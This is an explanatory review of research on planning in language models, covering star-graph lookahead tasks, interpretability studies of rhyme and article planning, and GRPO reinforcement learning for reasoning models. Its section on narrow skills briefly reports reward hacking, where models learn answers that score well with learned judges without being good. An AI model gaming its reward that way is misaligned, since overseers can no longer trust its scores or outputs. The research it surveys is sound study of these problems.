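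In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead. DeepSeek used a version of it to train its V3 model. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) argue that predicting distant tokens exactly is too hard to be useful. Their method, token order prediction, trains the network only to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. After the 7 in the two-arm example, the right ranking is 25, 18, 9, and the numbers on the other arm get no score. On G(5,5), their method was perfect and multi-token prediction failed. Frydenlund tried a similar ranking objective and found that it scaled better than the repairs that kept ordinary next-token training. It worked in all five runs on G(2,12) and G(3,12), and in three of five on G(2,15).

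*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state. This method succeeded on star graphs of every size tested, while multi-token prediction and two related methods did not.

A text diffusion model starts with a blank answer and fills in the positions over several rounds instead of from left to right, so it can write 18 next to the known goal and then work back to 25. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a left-to-right model has to uncover every edge between the goal and the centre before it writes one token. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several diffusion models reached near-perfect accuracy on G(5,5), where a next-token model stayed at one in five. Only filling in the path in reverse order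 gave a robust learning signal. When a model had to predict the first token of a block from the preceding text alone, it went back to guessing.

All of these methods require the network to work out something about the far end of the path before it sees the near end. It is harder to say which method is best, because the experiments used different networks and stars of different sizes. Frydenlund argues that the task is unsuitable for comparing new planning methods because small changes in the set-up affect the results so much.

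Zuhri and colleagues also trained models with up to seven billion weights on ordinary web text. At the largest size, token order prediction scored 55.6% on a test of school mathematics, against 53.5% for next-token prediction. On a harder mathematics test it did slightly worse, at 20.4% against 21.7%. A method that turns failure into perfect scores on a toy graph may therefore make very little difference to a language model's mathematics.

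Bachmann and Nagarajan doubted that reinforcement learning would solve the problem either, because it can reward only the plans a model happens to try. This worry is serious for long plans but less so for a five-arm star, where guessing succeeds a fifth of the time.

### When written steps help and when they hurt

The star task is hard partly because the hardest token in the answer comes first. Frydenlund's networks solved the task every time if they learned to write the path backwards first. But written working also causes problems. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained small models from scratch to find shortest paths, using either efficient or inefficient worked solutions. The models trained on inefficient solutions predicted the next token more confidently.

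In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) at Harvard ran a much larger experiment to test when written reasoning helps. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", each with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They fine-tuned pre-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to judge whether a statement was true. Some models learned to write out the proof before the verdict, and others to give the verdict immediately. The models trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

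Tong and colleagues compared four sets of statements that differed in breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, and depth is the number of steps in a proof, including any backtracking. Models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered at once on the two broad, shallow sets, especially among larger models, but they did worse on the two narrow, deep sets. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a seven-billion-weight model on the deepest set, which used versions of the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must hold two pigeons. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long.

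Despite appearances, this need not contradict the theory that written steps let a transformer solve problems too deep for a single pass. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, and a major cause of their failures on deep problems was that they never finished the proof and so never gave a verdict. Their failure to carry out the steps doesn't show that a single pass had worked out the proof. With only two possible verdicts, a model can also be right without any proof, for example by comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes in some pigeonhole statements.

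Tong and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on a simpler task, deciding whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. On distances longer than those in training, the accuracy of direct answers fell in proportion to 1/B², where B is the number of chains, while models that listed the chain first stayed accurate. Longer chains favoured direct answers, because the longest chain a network could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered directly, but only with the square root of its width when it listed the chain first. They attribute the slower growth to dilution, since the one symbol that matters in a long list is surrounded by many that don't.

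The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary published in November, gives dilution as the likely reason for the main result too. The paper is more cautious, saying that the two tasks may involve different mechanisms and that the errors on deep logic problems strongly suggest unfinished proofs.

All these models imitated fixed proofs. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, an attempt that never reaches a verdict would earn no reward, so training might discourage this failure. Tong and colleagues did not test that, and they say their results should not be read as a full account of models that learn to produce their own reasoning.

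### From toy graphs to the whole web

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects storytelling. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex and later reveals that he was a double agent. The author had to know about the reveal before writing the betrayal. A model trained on the finished story is given the betrayal first and can use it to predict the reveal, so it might learn to write arbitrary twists and explain them afterwards. They did not test this on stories, and the largest model they tested was GPT-2 Large, which is small by current standards.

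There are good reasons to expect models to learn to look ahead more easily from web text than from star graphs. Every star in the original experiment had the same shape, whereas the web contains problems of all lengths, including the short ones that Frydenlund found networks need. Words also carry meaning, unlike the arbitrary node numbers in the graphs. Writers often give the end before the beginning, as when a scientific abstract states the conclusion before the argument. *Looking beyond the next token* does something similar by inserting a later piece of the path. None of these experiments measured how much such text helps.

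However, GPT-2 Large failed under ordinary next-token training even though it was pre-trained, and far larger models still have trouble with distant goals. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested large reasoning models on finding the next node on the shortest path through a graph. Accuracy generally fell as the required lookahead grew, and it fell sooner when the graph had more branches. These models could write out their reasoning before answering, so their errors may not have the same cause as the failures on star graphs.

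Frydenlund expects the problem to have little effect on today's large models but thinks it could become more common as developers add reasoning tasks to pre-training. The risk is greatest in tasks where each token of the answer follows directly from the one before. A developer who generated millions of puzzles of the same size, each with a step-by-step answer, could recreate the conditions of the star experiment by accident.

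## Studies of model internals: do models plan before they write?

The networks in the star experiments learned a single puzzle. Models trained on ordinary text often face milder lookahead tasks, such as rhyming. The second line of a couplet has to end on a given sound, and the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it. A model could choose the rhyme first and write the line towards it, or start the line without a rhyme and choose one near the end. Either method can produce a good couplet, so researchers have looked inside the networks to find out which one models use.

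### Decoding a word is not enough

Researchers can train a small program called a probe that takes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at each layer, and predicts what the model will write later. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 reported that such probes work, and some called this planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can pick up information the model never uses.

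Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked them to add a sentence introducing a new animal. A probe could often predict which of four common animals would appear from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activations there already determined the animal, the model should have produced the other animal instead. It did so less than 10% of the time, and usually still produced the original animal.

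The swap doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could still read the rest of the original prompt. But the sentences showed no sign of one. When a model wrote about "a small, curious fox" in a garage, the adjectives would have suited a mouse equally well. The probe may have learned only which animals tend to appear in which settings.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model's representation of a future word causes it to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, since "is" would come next whatever the capital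 was.

### Rabbit and habit

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that gave evidence of both. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns of activity that each tend to correspond to one concept. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, since "like a starving" would not have worked with "habit". The researchers could also make the line end in "green" by inserting features for that word, although it doesn't rhyme with the first line.

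These results are hard to explain unless the model was planning. However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that the results come from a few examples in one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The method also takes a lot of compute, because finding the features requires training a large second network. Later researchers used open models and, in some cases, simpler tools.

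### A plan one word long

Hanna and Ameisen, one of whom also worked on the Haiku study, tested whether models plan one word ahead. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, one solved example followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant". The model has to write "an" first, but "an" is correct only because of the noun that follows.

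Only the 14B model was reliable, choosing "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. Smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. In a similar task, the models read that four of five dogs had left and had to continue from "Now there". Small models wrote "are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb. The 8B model made no mistakes on this task, so the size at which planning becomes reliable depends on the task.

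Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see how the 14B model arrived at "an". Transcoders are extra networks that reproduce part of each layer's computation with only a few features active at a time. By the time the model reached "is", the description of the job had activated features for accountants. These features activated others that promote words beginning with "acc", which then activated features that promote "an".

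They then changed the features to test whether this chain was real. In sentences where a model had correctly chosen "an", setting the accountant features to zero made "an" less likely. In sentences where it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. These changes had little effect when the right answer was "a", probably because models write "a" by default and need a plan only to override it.

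The accountant features might have promoted "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. So Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the test. Most of the effect disappeared, which means the accountant features worked largely through the intermediate steps.

Hanna and Ameisen found the same kind of mechanism for "is 1", which helps answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. They argue that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1". The mechanism isn't universal, since on a Spanish version with "el" and "la" they found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

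### Couplets in open models

The same Qwen-3 models did much less planning in verse. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete couplets from 985 opening lines, and the 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These directed the model's attention to the end of the first line, where it found the rhyme sound and then wrote a matching word.

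Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Words in the middle of the second line changed too, but they didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme. To test whether they did, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and altered versions of that line, then had the model complete each version while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either version. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that even the larger models seldom plan backward in couplets.

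There are hints of backward planning over short phrases. In a few of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for "night" became active early enough to help produce "in the night". But boosting features like this in ordinary stories produced coherent text with the chosen word and a suitable lead-up in only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs.

Maar and colleagues came to a far more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used a simpler method called steering. To move a model from rhymes with "sing" to rhymes with "light", they computed

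v = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

and added v to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line. In all but the weakest rhymers, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. With Gemma-2 9B, for example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

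They also tested for backward planning. They deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the line. "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to someone who has never seen the first line. All 23 models restored the right rhyme sound more often than chance, and they did about as well on steered lines as on ordinary ones.

Steering also worked on questions whose possible answers take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". In all 23 models, steering towards the other noun shifted the choice between "a" and "an". In a smaller experiment, Gemma-3 27B normally wrote "are 3" when a prompt described seven keys, four of them lost. After steering towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When Maar and colleagues typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1". The verb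 alone couldn't have produced the wrong number, so steering must have changed a representation of the answer that affected both words. These figures come from one prompt, and the effect was usually weaker.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly over what counts as a plan. In the Haiku study, the model planned for a particular word, "rabbit", which it had chosen itself. In most of Maar and colleagues' couplets, the models planned for a sound, which the first line had already supplied. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the specific words "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word moved by at most 20% in Gemma-2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3 27B.

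Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count only plans for a specific token. They require a feature that promotes the future token. Suppressing that feature must change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the future token. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2 2B, which generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word, so the researchers classified the line as improvised. A model could easily fail this test but pass the one for rhyme sounds.

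It also matters where researchers intervene. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is a lot like changing that word in the prompt. A model that gave no thought to the rhyme until the final moment would respond to either change by rhyming with the new word. An intervention at the line break is more telling. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two by copying activations from a line with a different ending, such as "fear" in place of "fright", into the original run. They counted how often the second line then took the new rhyme:

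| Model | Activations copied at the last word | Activations copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used that information. This is the clearest case so far of models not using a future word that researchers can decode. Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of prompts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3 27B and Gemma-2 9B. The models therefore differ, and size can't be the whole reason, since the largest is the 70B Llama model. Nobody has explained why the Gemma models differ from the others.

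Hanna and Ameisen may have found so little backward planning because their test was harder to pass than Maar and colleagues' test. Both groups tested Qwen-3, so differences between models don't explain the result. A model passes Maar and colleagues' test if its lines lean even slightly towards the right rhyme, so choosing the rhyme two words before the end could be enough. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered line led up to the new rhyme better than the original did, but they were already steering the model strongly towards that rhyme, which could hide a small benefit. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, which probably weakened the intervention.

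The results are consistent with each other if, in most models, the rhyme shapes the last few words of a line and rarely the whole line. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, units that use information from particular earlier tokens. These heads mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Gemma-3 27B may plan further ahead, since in one example steering changed its most likely continuation right after the first word.

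### Plans in computer code

Code is a useful comparison because an early choice can commit a programmer to a particular solution. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36.

In one task, the model had to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the mark. It wrote the name of the list followed by a comma, which allowed it to add an instruction to sort by item 1 (the second item, since Python counts from 0). A feature promoting "1" was already active when it wrote the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. This looks like backward planning over about eight tokens, but it is weaker evidence than the "is 1" experiment because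 strong suppression can break a program for reasons unrelated to planning. In some of the unclassified cases, it reduced the output to nonsense.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, which solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for two competing formulas and followed the wrong one. When they suppressed the features for that formula, the model answered correctly. They concluded that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. The sample is small, and the comparison favours the tuned model because they kept only tasks that it had solved.

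### False first steps

A model might also have the information it needs for a good plan and still begin badly. Yan and colleagues, as mentioned in connection with theory, blame the unfamiliarity of prompts written by people. They treat the model as weighing possible continuations s of a prompt I by

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

The first factor measures how well a continuation fits the prompt, and the second measures how common that kind of continuation is in general. When the prompt is unfamiliar, many continuations seem to fit, so how common each kind is determines the first step. As the model generates more text, the first factor gains influence and the model switches to the plan that fits the prompt.

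This predicts a false start followed by a correction. In the bell-curve experiment, both models tended to begin too low and then settle close to the true average. Starting from the model's own numbers should remove the false start. For Llama, it did when the true average was 50 or 10 (the case described earlier), and it mostly did at 0. But at 30 and −30, the first number ended up further from the true average than before. The model's own numbers may have drifted by then, so these two results don't refute the theory, but they leave the evidence for it mixed.

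The bigger problem is that a model could start badly and improve without any plan, by re-estimating the average before writing each number. Yan and colleagues decoded future numbers from activations but never changed the activations to see what happened, so their study doesn't meet even the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

### How far the evidence reaches

Language models can plan a short way ahead without any training in reasoning. Maar and colleagues could steer both base and instruction-tuned models, although the tuned models usually scored higher. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing between "a" and "an". Next-token prediction evidently teaches some planning, which contradicts the strongest form of the claim that language models cannot plan because of how they are trained.

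But next-token training seems to teach planning piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found different ones for couplets and questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan only where doing so noticeably improves its predictions. Teacher forcing keeps the benefit small, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". They expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure to plan, since a model then has to continue from its own early mistakes, but they didn't test this. The later discussion of transfer studies covers how reinforcement learning changes internal features.

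The plans in these experiments cover a word, a phrase or at most a line. None of the experiments required a model to put a series of actions in order, as Blocksworld does. Longer plans could exist without being detected, because all the methods can miss parts of a model's computation. Hanna and Ameisen's tracing method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it misses a plan that works by changing those patterns. Transcoders also fail to capture some features, so a plan that depends on those features could seem to be absent. Anthropic acknowledges that its method reveals only part of what happens inside Claude.

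Interventions can also make planning look more important than it is. Boosting a feature to several times its normal strength shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3 27B normally reads the rhyme at the line break or responds to it only when someone inserts it.

Plans that aren't tied to a specific word would be the hardest to find. Researchers can look for "rabbit" because they know the line will end with it, but a hidden aim that influenced a whole page of advice might never appear as a single token. Hanna and Ameisen think researchers could trace such an aim back from a broader behaviour, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, but few have tried. None of these experiments examined a model's internals while it was writing a long chain of thought, where reasoning models do much of their planning.

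## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

Reasoning models write long chains of thought because reinforcement learning has made such text more likely. Most published cases use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents too. A single step of GRPO is simple enough to work through by hand, and several of the method's limits follow from the arithmetic.

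### One training step

A training step starts with a problem, such as the Blocksworld task in which the orange block has to end up on the red one. The model writes a group of rollouts, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ. The verifier gives each rollout a reward r of 1 if the orange block ends up on the red one and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight succeed.

GRPO scores each rollout against the rest of its group. The score is called the advantage:

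A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward here is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Successes count for more when they are rare, so if only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65, but if seven were correct, each would get only +0.38.

Every token in a rollout then inherits that rollout's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token of the two correct rollouts more likely in its context, and each token of the six wrong ones less likely. In full, it maximises the average over all rollouts of

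(1/n) · Σₜ min(ρₜ · A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where n is the number of tokens in the rollout and Σₜ adds up over all of them. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out the formula in this per-token form. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio within ε of 1. With ε at 0.2, the formula gives no further credit once a token in a correct rollout has become 20% more likely, or a token in a wrong one 20% less likely. This stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. The model then writes fresh rollouts and the cycle repeats.

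While ρₜ is still 1, the update is the same as next-token training on the model's own text, except that each token is weighted by A. Unlike imitation, the update also makes the tokens in failed attempts less likely.

DeepSeek's version also penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty matters less when a fixed rule checks the answers. The penalty was useful when the reward came from a second network trained on human preferences, because such a network becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, a problem that a fixed rule doesn't have.

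GRPO's main saving comes from using the group's average reward in place of a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains such a network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, since the model may later discard what it has written.

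Comparing rollouts within a group fails when they all receive the same reward. If none of the eight rollouts is correct, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. If all eight are correct, every reward is 1 and so is the mean. In both cases r − mean is zero for every rollout, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's answers have no effect on any token.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI wrote that the training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. But OpenAI didn't disclose the algorithm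 or the training data, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which followed in January 2025, is much better documented. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to this model, without first training it to imitate examples. In a short prompt, DeepSeek instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

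The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to using the tags. A program checked each answer against an answer key or by running code on test cases. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when graded on its most common answer across several attempts at each question. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. These jumps fit the theory described earlier that each written token adds computation.

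The model also began to reconsider its work more often. In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation. DeepSeek reported that the model's use of the word "wait" increased suddenly during training, and that it also checked its work and explored alternative solutions more.

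*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) identifies four of these habits. Backtracking means noticing an error and explicitly revising the method, and verification means systematically checking intermediate results. The other two are setting subgoals and working through all the possible cases. These habits are close to the abilities that separate a planner from a system that only reacts, especially the ability to revise steps that fail. In Miranda's model of errors, they would raise r, the chance of recovering from an error.

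R1-Zero was a poor general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added imitation of several thousand cleaned-up chains of thought, further rounds of reinforcement learning and imitation, and rewards for helpfulness. R1 scored 83.3% on the same test. The first round of imitation improved instruction following but cut AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 59.0%, and more reinforcement learning brought it back to 74.0%.

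### How much was already there?

DeepSeek called R1-Zero's development "self-evolution", but reported in an appendix that the base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concluded that this training let V3-Base produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

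Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base 500 mathematics questions with R1-Zero's prompt. Before any reinforcement learning, the model already wrote "wait" and "aha" and proposed to check its work. Training made this more common in R1-Zero, but the answers in which R1-Zero reflected weren't necessarily more accurate, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in accuracy came from reflection.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked how often many open models wrote the word "wait" over the course of their training. They found 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still hardly ever wrote "wait". Similar phrases, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't replace it.

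OLMo-3 learned to write "wait" from training text, before reinforcement learning. Its developers released the model from every stage of training, so the change can be traced. After the main part of pre-training, it wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage of next-token prediction on selected text that included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to between 12 and 13. Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions to see how the model would react. After reinforcement learning, words like "wait" became a better sign of an error, although the model also used them more freely.

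Counting words can miss cases where a model rechecks a sum without stating that it is doing so. Using another model to judge the reasoning can also mislead, because Kou and colleagues found that automated judges could reverse the trends seen by human readers. Still, the results fit how GRPO works. It can make a token more likely only after the model has sampled it, so one would expect it to spread the base model's useful habits more easily than it creates new ones. Repeated-sampling studies address the separate question of whether long training can combine those habits into new abilities.

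Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question and 0.0% when given R1-Zero's prompt. A developer who started from that prompt would record a large gain just from adapting the model to it. This is less of a concern for R1-Zero, since V3-Base responded to questions better with the prompt than without it. It matters more for the many small replications that used Qwen models. Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random, as the later discussion of controlled comparisons explains.

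Longer answers are also ambiguous evidence. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours long answers among the wrong ones. When they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy held up. But the bias can't explain why accuracy rises, and it isn't the only cause of long answers. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues report that answers also grew too long in the first stage of a trillion-parameter run that didn't divide by length.

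Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning are getting harder to interpret as base models change. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models whose pre-training data included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, some of it written to demonstrate reasoning and planning. Mid-training then added records of agents at work. Such a base model has learned from more than ordinary web text, so it may already have some of the abilities that reinforcement learning once appeared to add.

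### Tools and long tasks

R1-Zero answered self-contained questions, but in 2026 developers use much the same algorithm to train agents. In these rollouts, the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result is added to the text before the model continues. The model can therefore change its plan after a failed test or an empty search result. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open model, explains that the update applies only to the tokens the model wrote, not to the results, which the model didn't choose.

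The verifier has to change as well. GLM-5's developers turned real bug reports into more than 10,000 training environments in nine programming languages. Each environment has some tests that fail until the model fixes the bug and others that must keep passing, to check that the fix doesn't break anything else. The developers also built command-line tasks and questions that require evidence from several web pages.

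The scale of training has grown too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that simultaneously runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a model can act safely. The training system handles sequences of a million tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026) also reports training agents at that length, with sandboxes that keep their state as the work goes on.

Several developers now train specialist models and combine them. K2-Horizon's largest model began as five specialists, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when not to answer. Its developers merged the specialists' weights, then used imitation to fill the gaps. DeepSeek trained its V4 specialists with GRPO and combined more than ten of them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own rollouts and learns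 to match the specialists' probabilities at every token. This gives the final model separate guidance for each token, which GRPO can't provide.

### Why the skills tend to be narrow

The GRPO formula would work with any reward, not just rewards for mathematics or code. In practice, though, four features of the method make what a model learns depend on the tasks it trains on.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to check the model's answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because it was hard to determine whether they were correct, and kept problems that end in a number or an expression. Essays, advice and long-term strategy are even harder to check. A second model can score them, but the model in training may then learn to produce answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek saw this happen when it trained R1 for too long on rewards based on human preferences,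 so it used those rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Developers have since extended reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify, using judges that give a less reliable reward. DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers to such tasks against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. *GLM-5* describes a mixture of fixed rules, trained scoring networks and language models as judges. The scoring networks are efficient but easier to exploit than the language models, which are less consistent.

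Even with a perfect answer key, training can reward bad reasoning, because only the final answer is checked. R1's data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will be right in two of eight rollouts on average, as in the worked example. Both lucky rollouts get +1.73 on every token, including any bad reasoning. Over many questions the luck should average out, because the same reasoning will fail as often as chance predicts. But reasoning that is generally wrong but happens to work on the training questions will keep earning rewards.

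The model also learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success only 7.7% of the time. A group of 32, the size used for GLM-5, raises that to 27.5%. If the chance is 0.1%, the larger group contains no successes 97% of the time. Developers therefore choose problems carefully. GLM-5's developers looked for problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could solve.

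This limit is severe for long plans. If a plan requires 20 choices between two moves and only one sequence works, random attempts succeed about once in a million. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-arm star, by contrast, at least one of eight random guesses will be right 83% of the time. Yet a lucky guess might not help much there, because it reveals only the correct first step, which the ordinary training text had already provided. Reinforcement learning would help more if some rollouts happened to trace the path backwards in writing before answering, because it could then make that method more common.

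Another problem is that one reward covers the whole attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews research on this problem, known as credit assignment. An attempt at a hard competition problem can take 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, and an agent's attempt often takes 100,000 to 500,000. If an agent makes one fatal mistake on its third turn and then dozens of good decisions, GRPO penalises the good decisions as much as the mistake.

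The blocks task shows why the method still works. Suppose both correct rollouts lift yellow first, as do three of the six wrong ones, which make their mistakes later. The other three lift red first. If all eight are equally long, lifting yellow first gets a total of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or +1.73, while lifting red first gets −1.73. The good first move gets the higher total even though it appeared in more failures than successes.

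But this takes many comparable attempts. A choice that comes up in every rollout gets a clear signal, while the signal for a rare one is mostly lost among thousands of other tokens. General routines such as checking a sum are therefore easier to learn than the right response to an unusual situation. Training can also reinforce moves that are unnecessary but harmless. If one of the correct rollouts took red down needlessly, as GPT-4 did, those moves would get +1.73 too, because the verifier checks only where the blocks end up. Zhang counts 56 methods that try to divide the credit more finely by estimating the value of individual tokens, steps or turns.

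Finally, the choice of tasks determines which habits reinforcement learning rewards. If every training problem has an answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, admitting ignorance never gets a higher reward than guessing. Asking a question doesn't help either if every prompt contains all the necessary information. Training only on such problems therefore doesn't encourage either habit, though both would be useful to someone planning a wedding or a business. K2-Horizon's developers included declining to answer in one expert's training.

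R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. Its reward didn't depend on how readable the reasoning was, so training didn't push the model to stick to one language. When DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, the reasoning became more readable and performance fell slightly.

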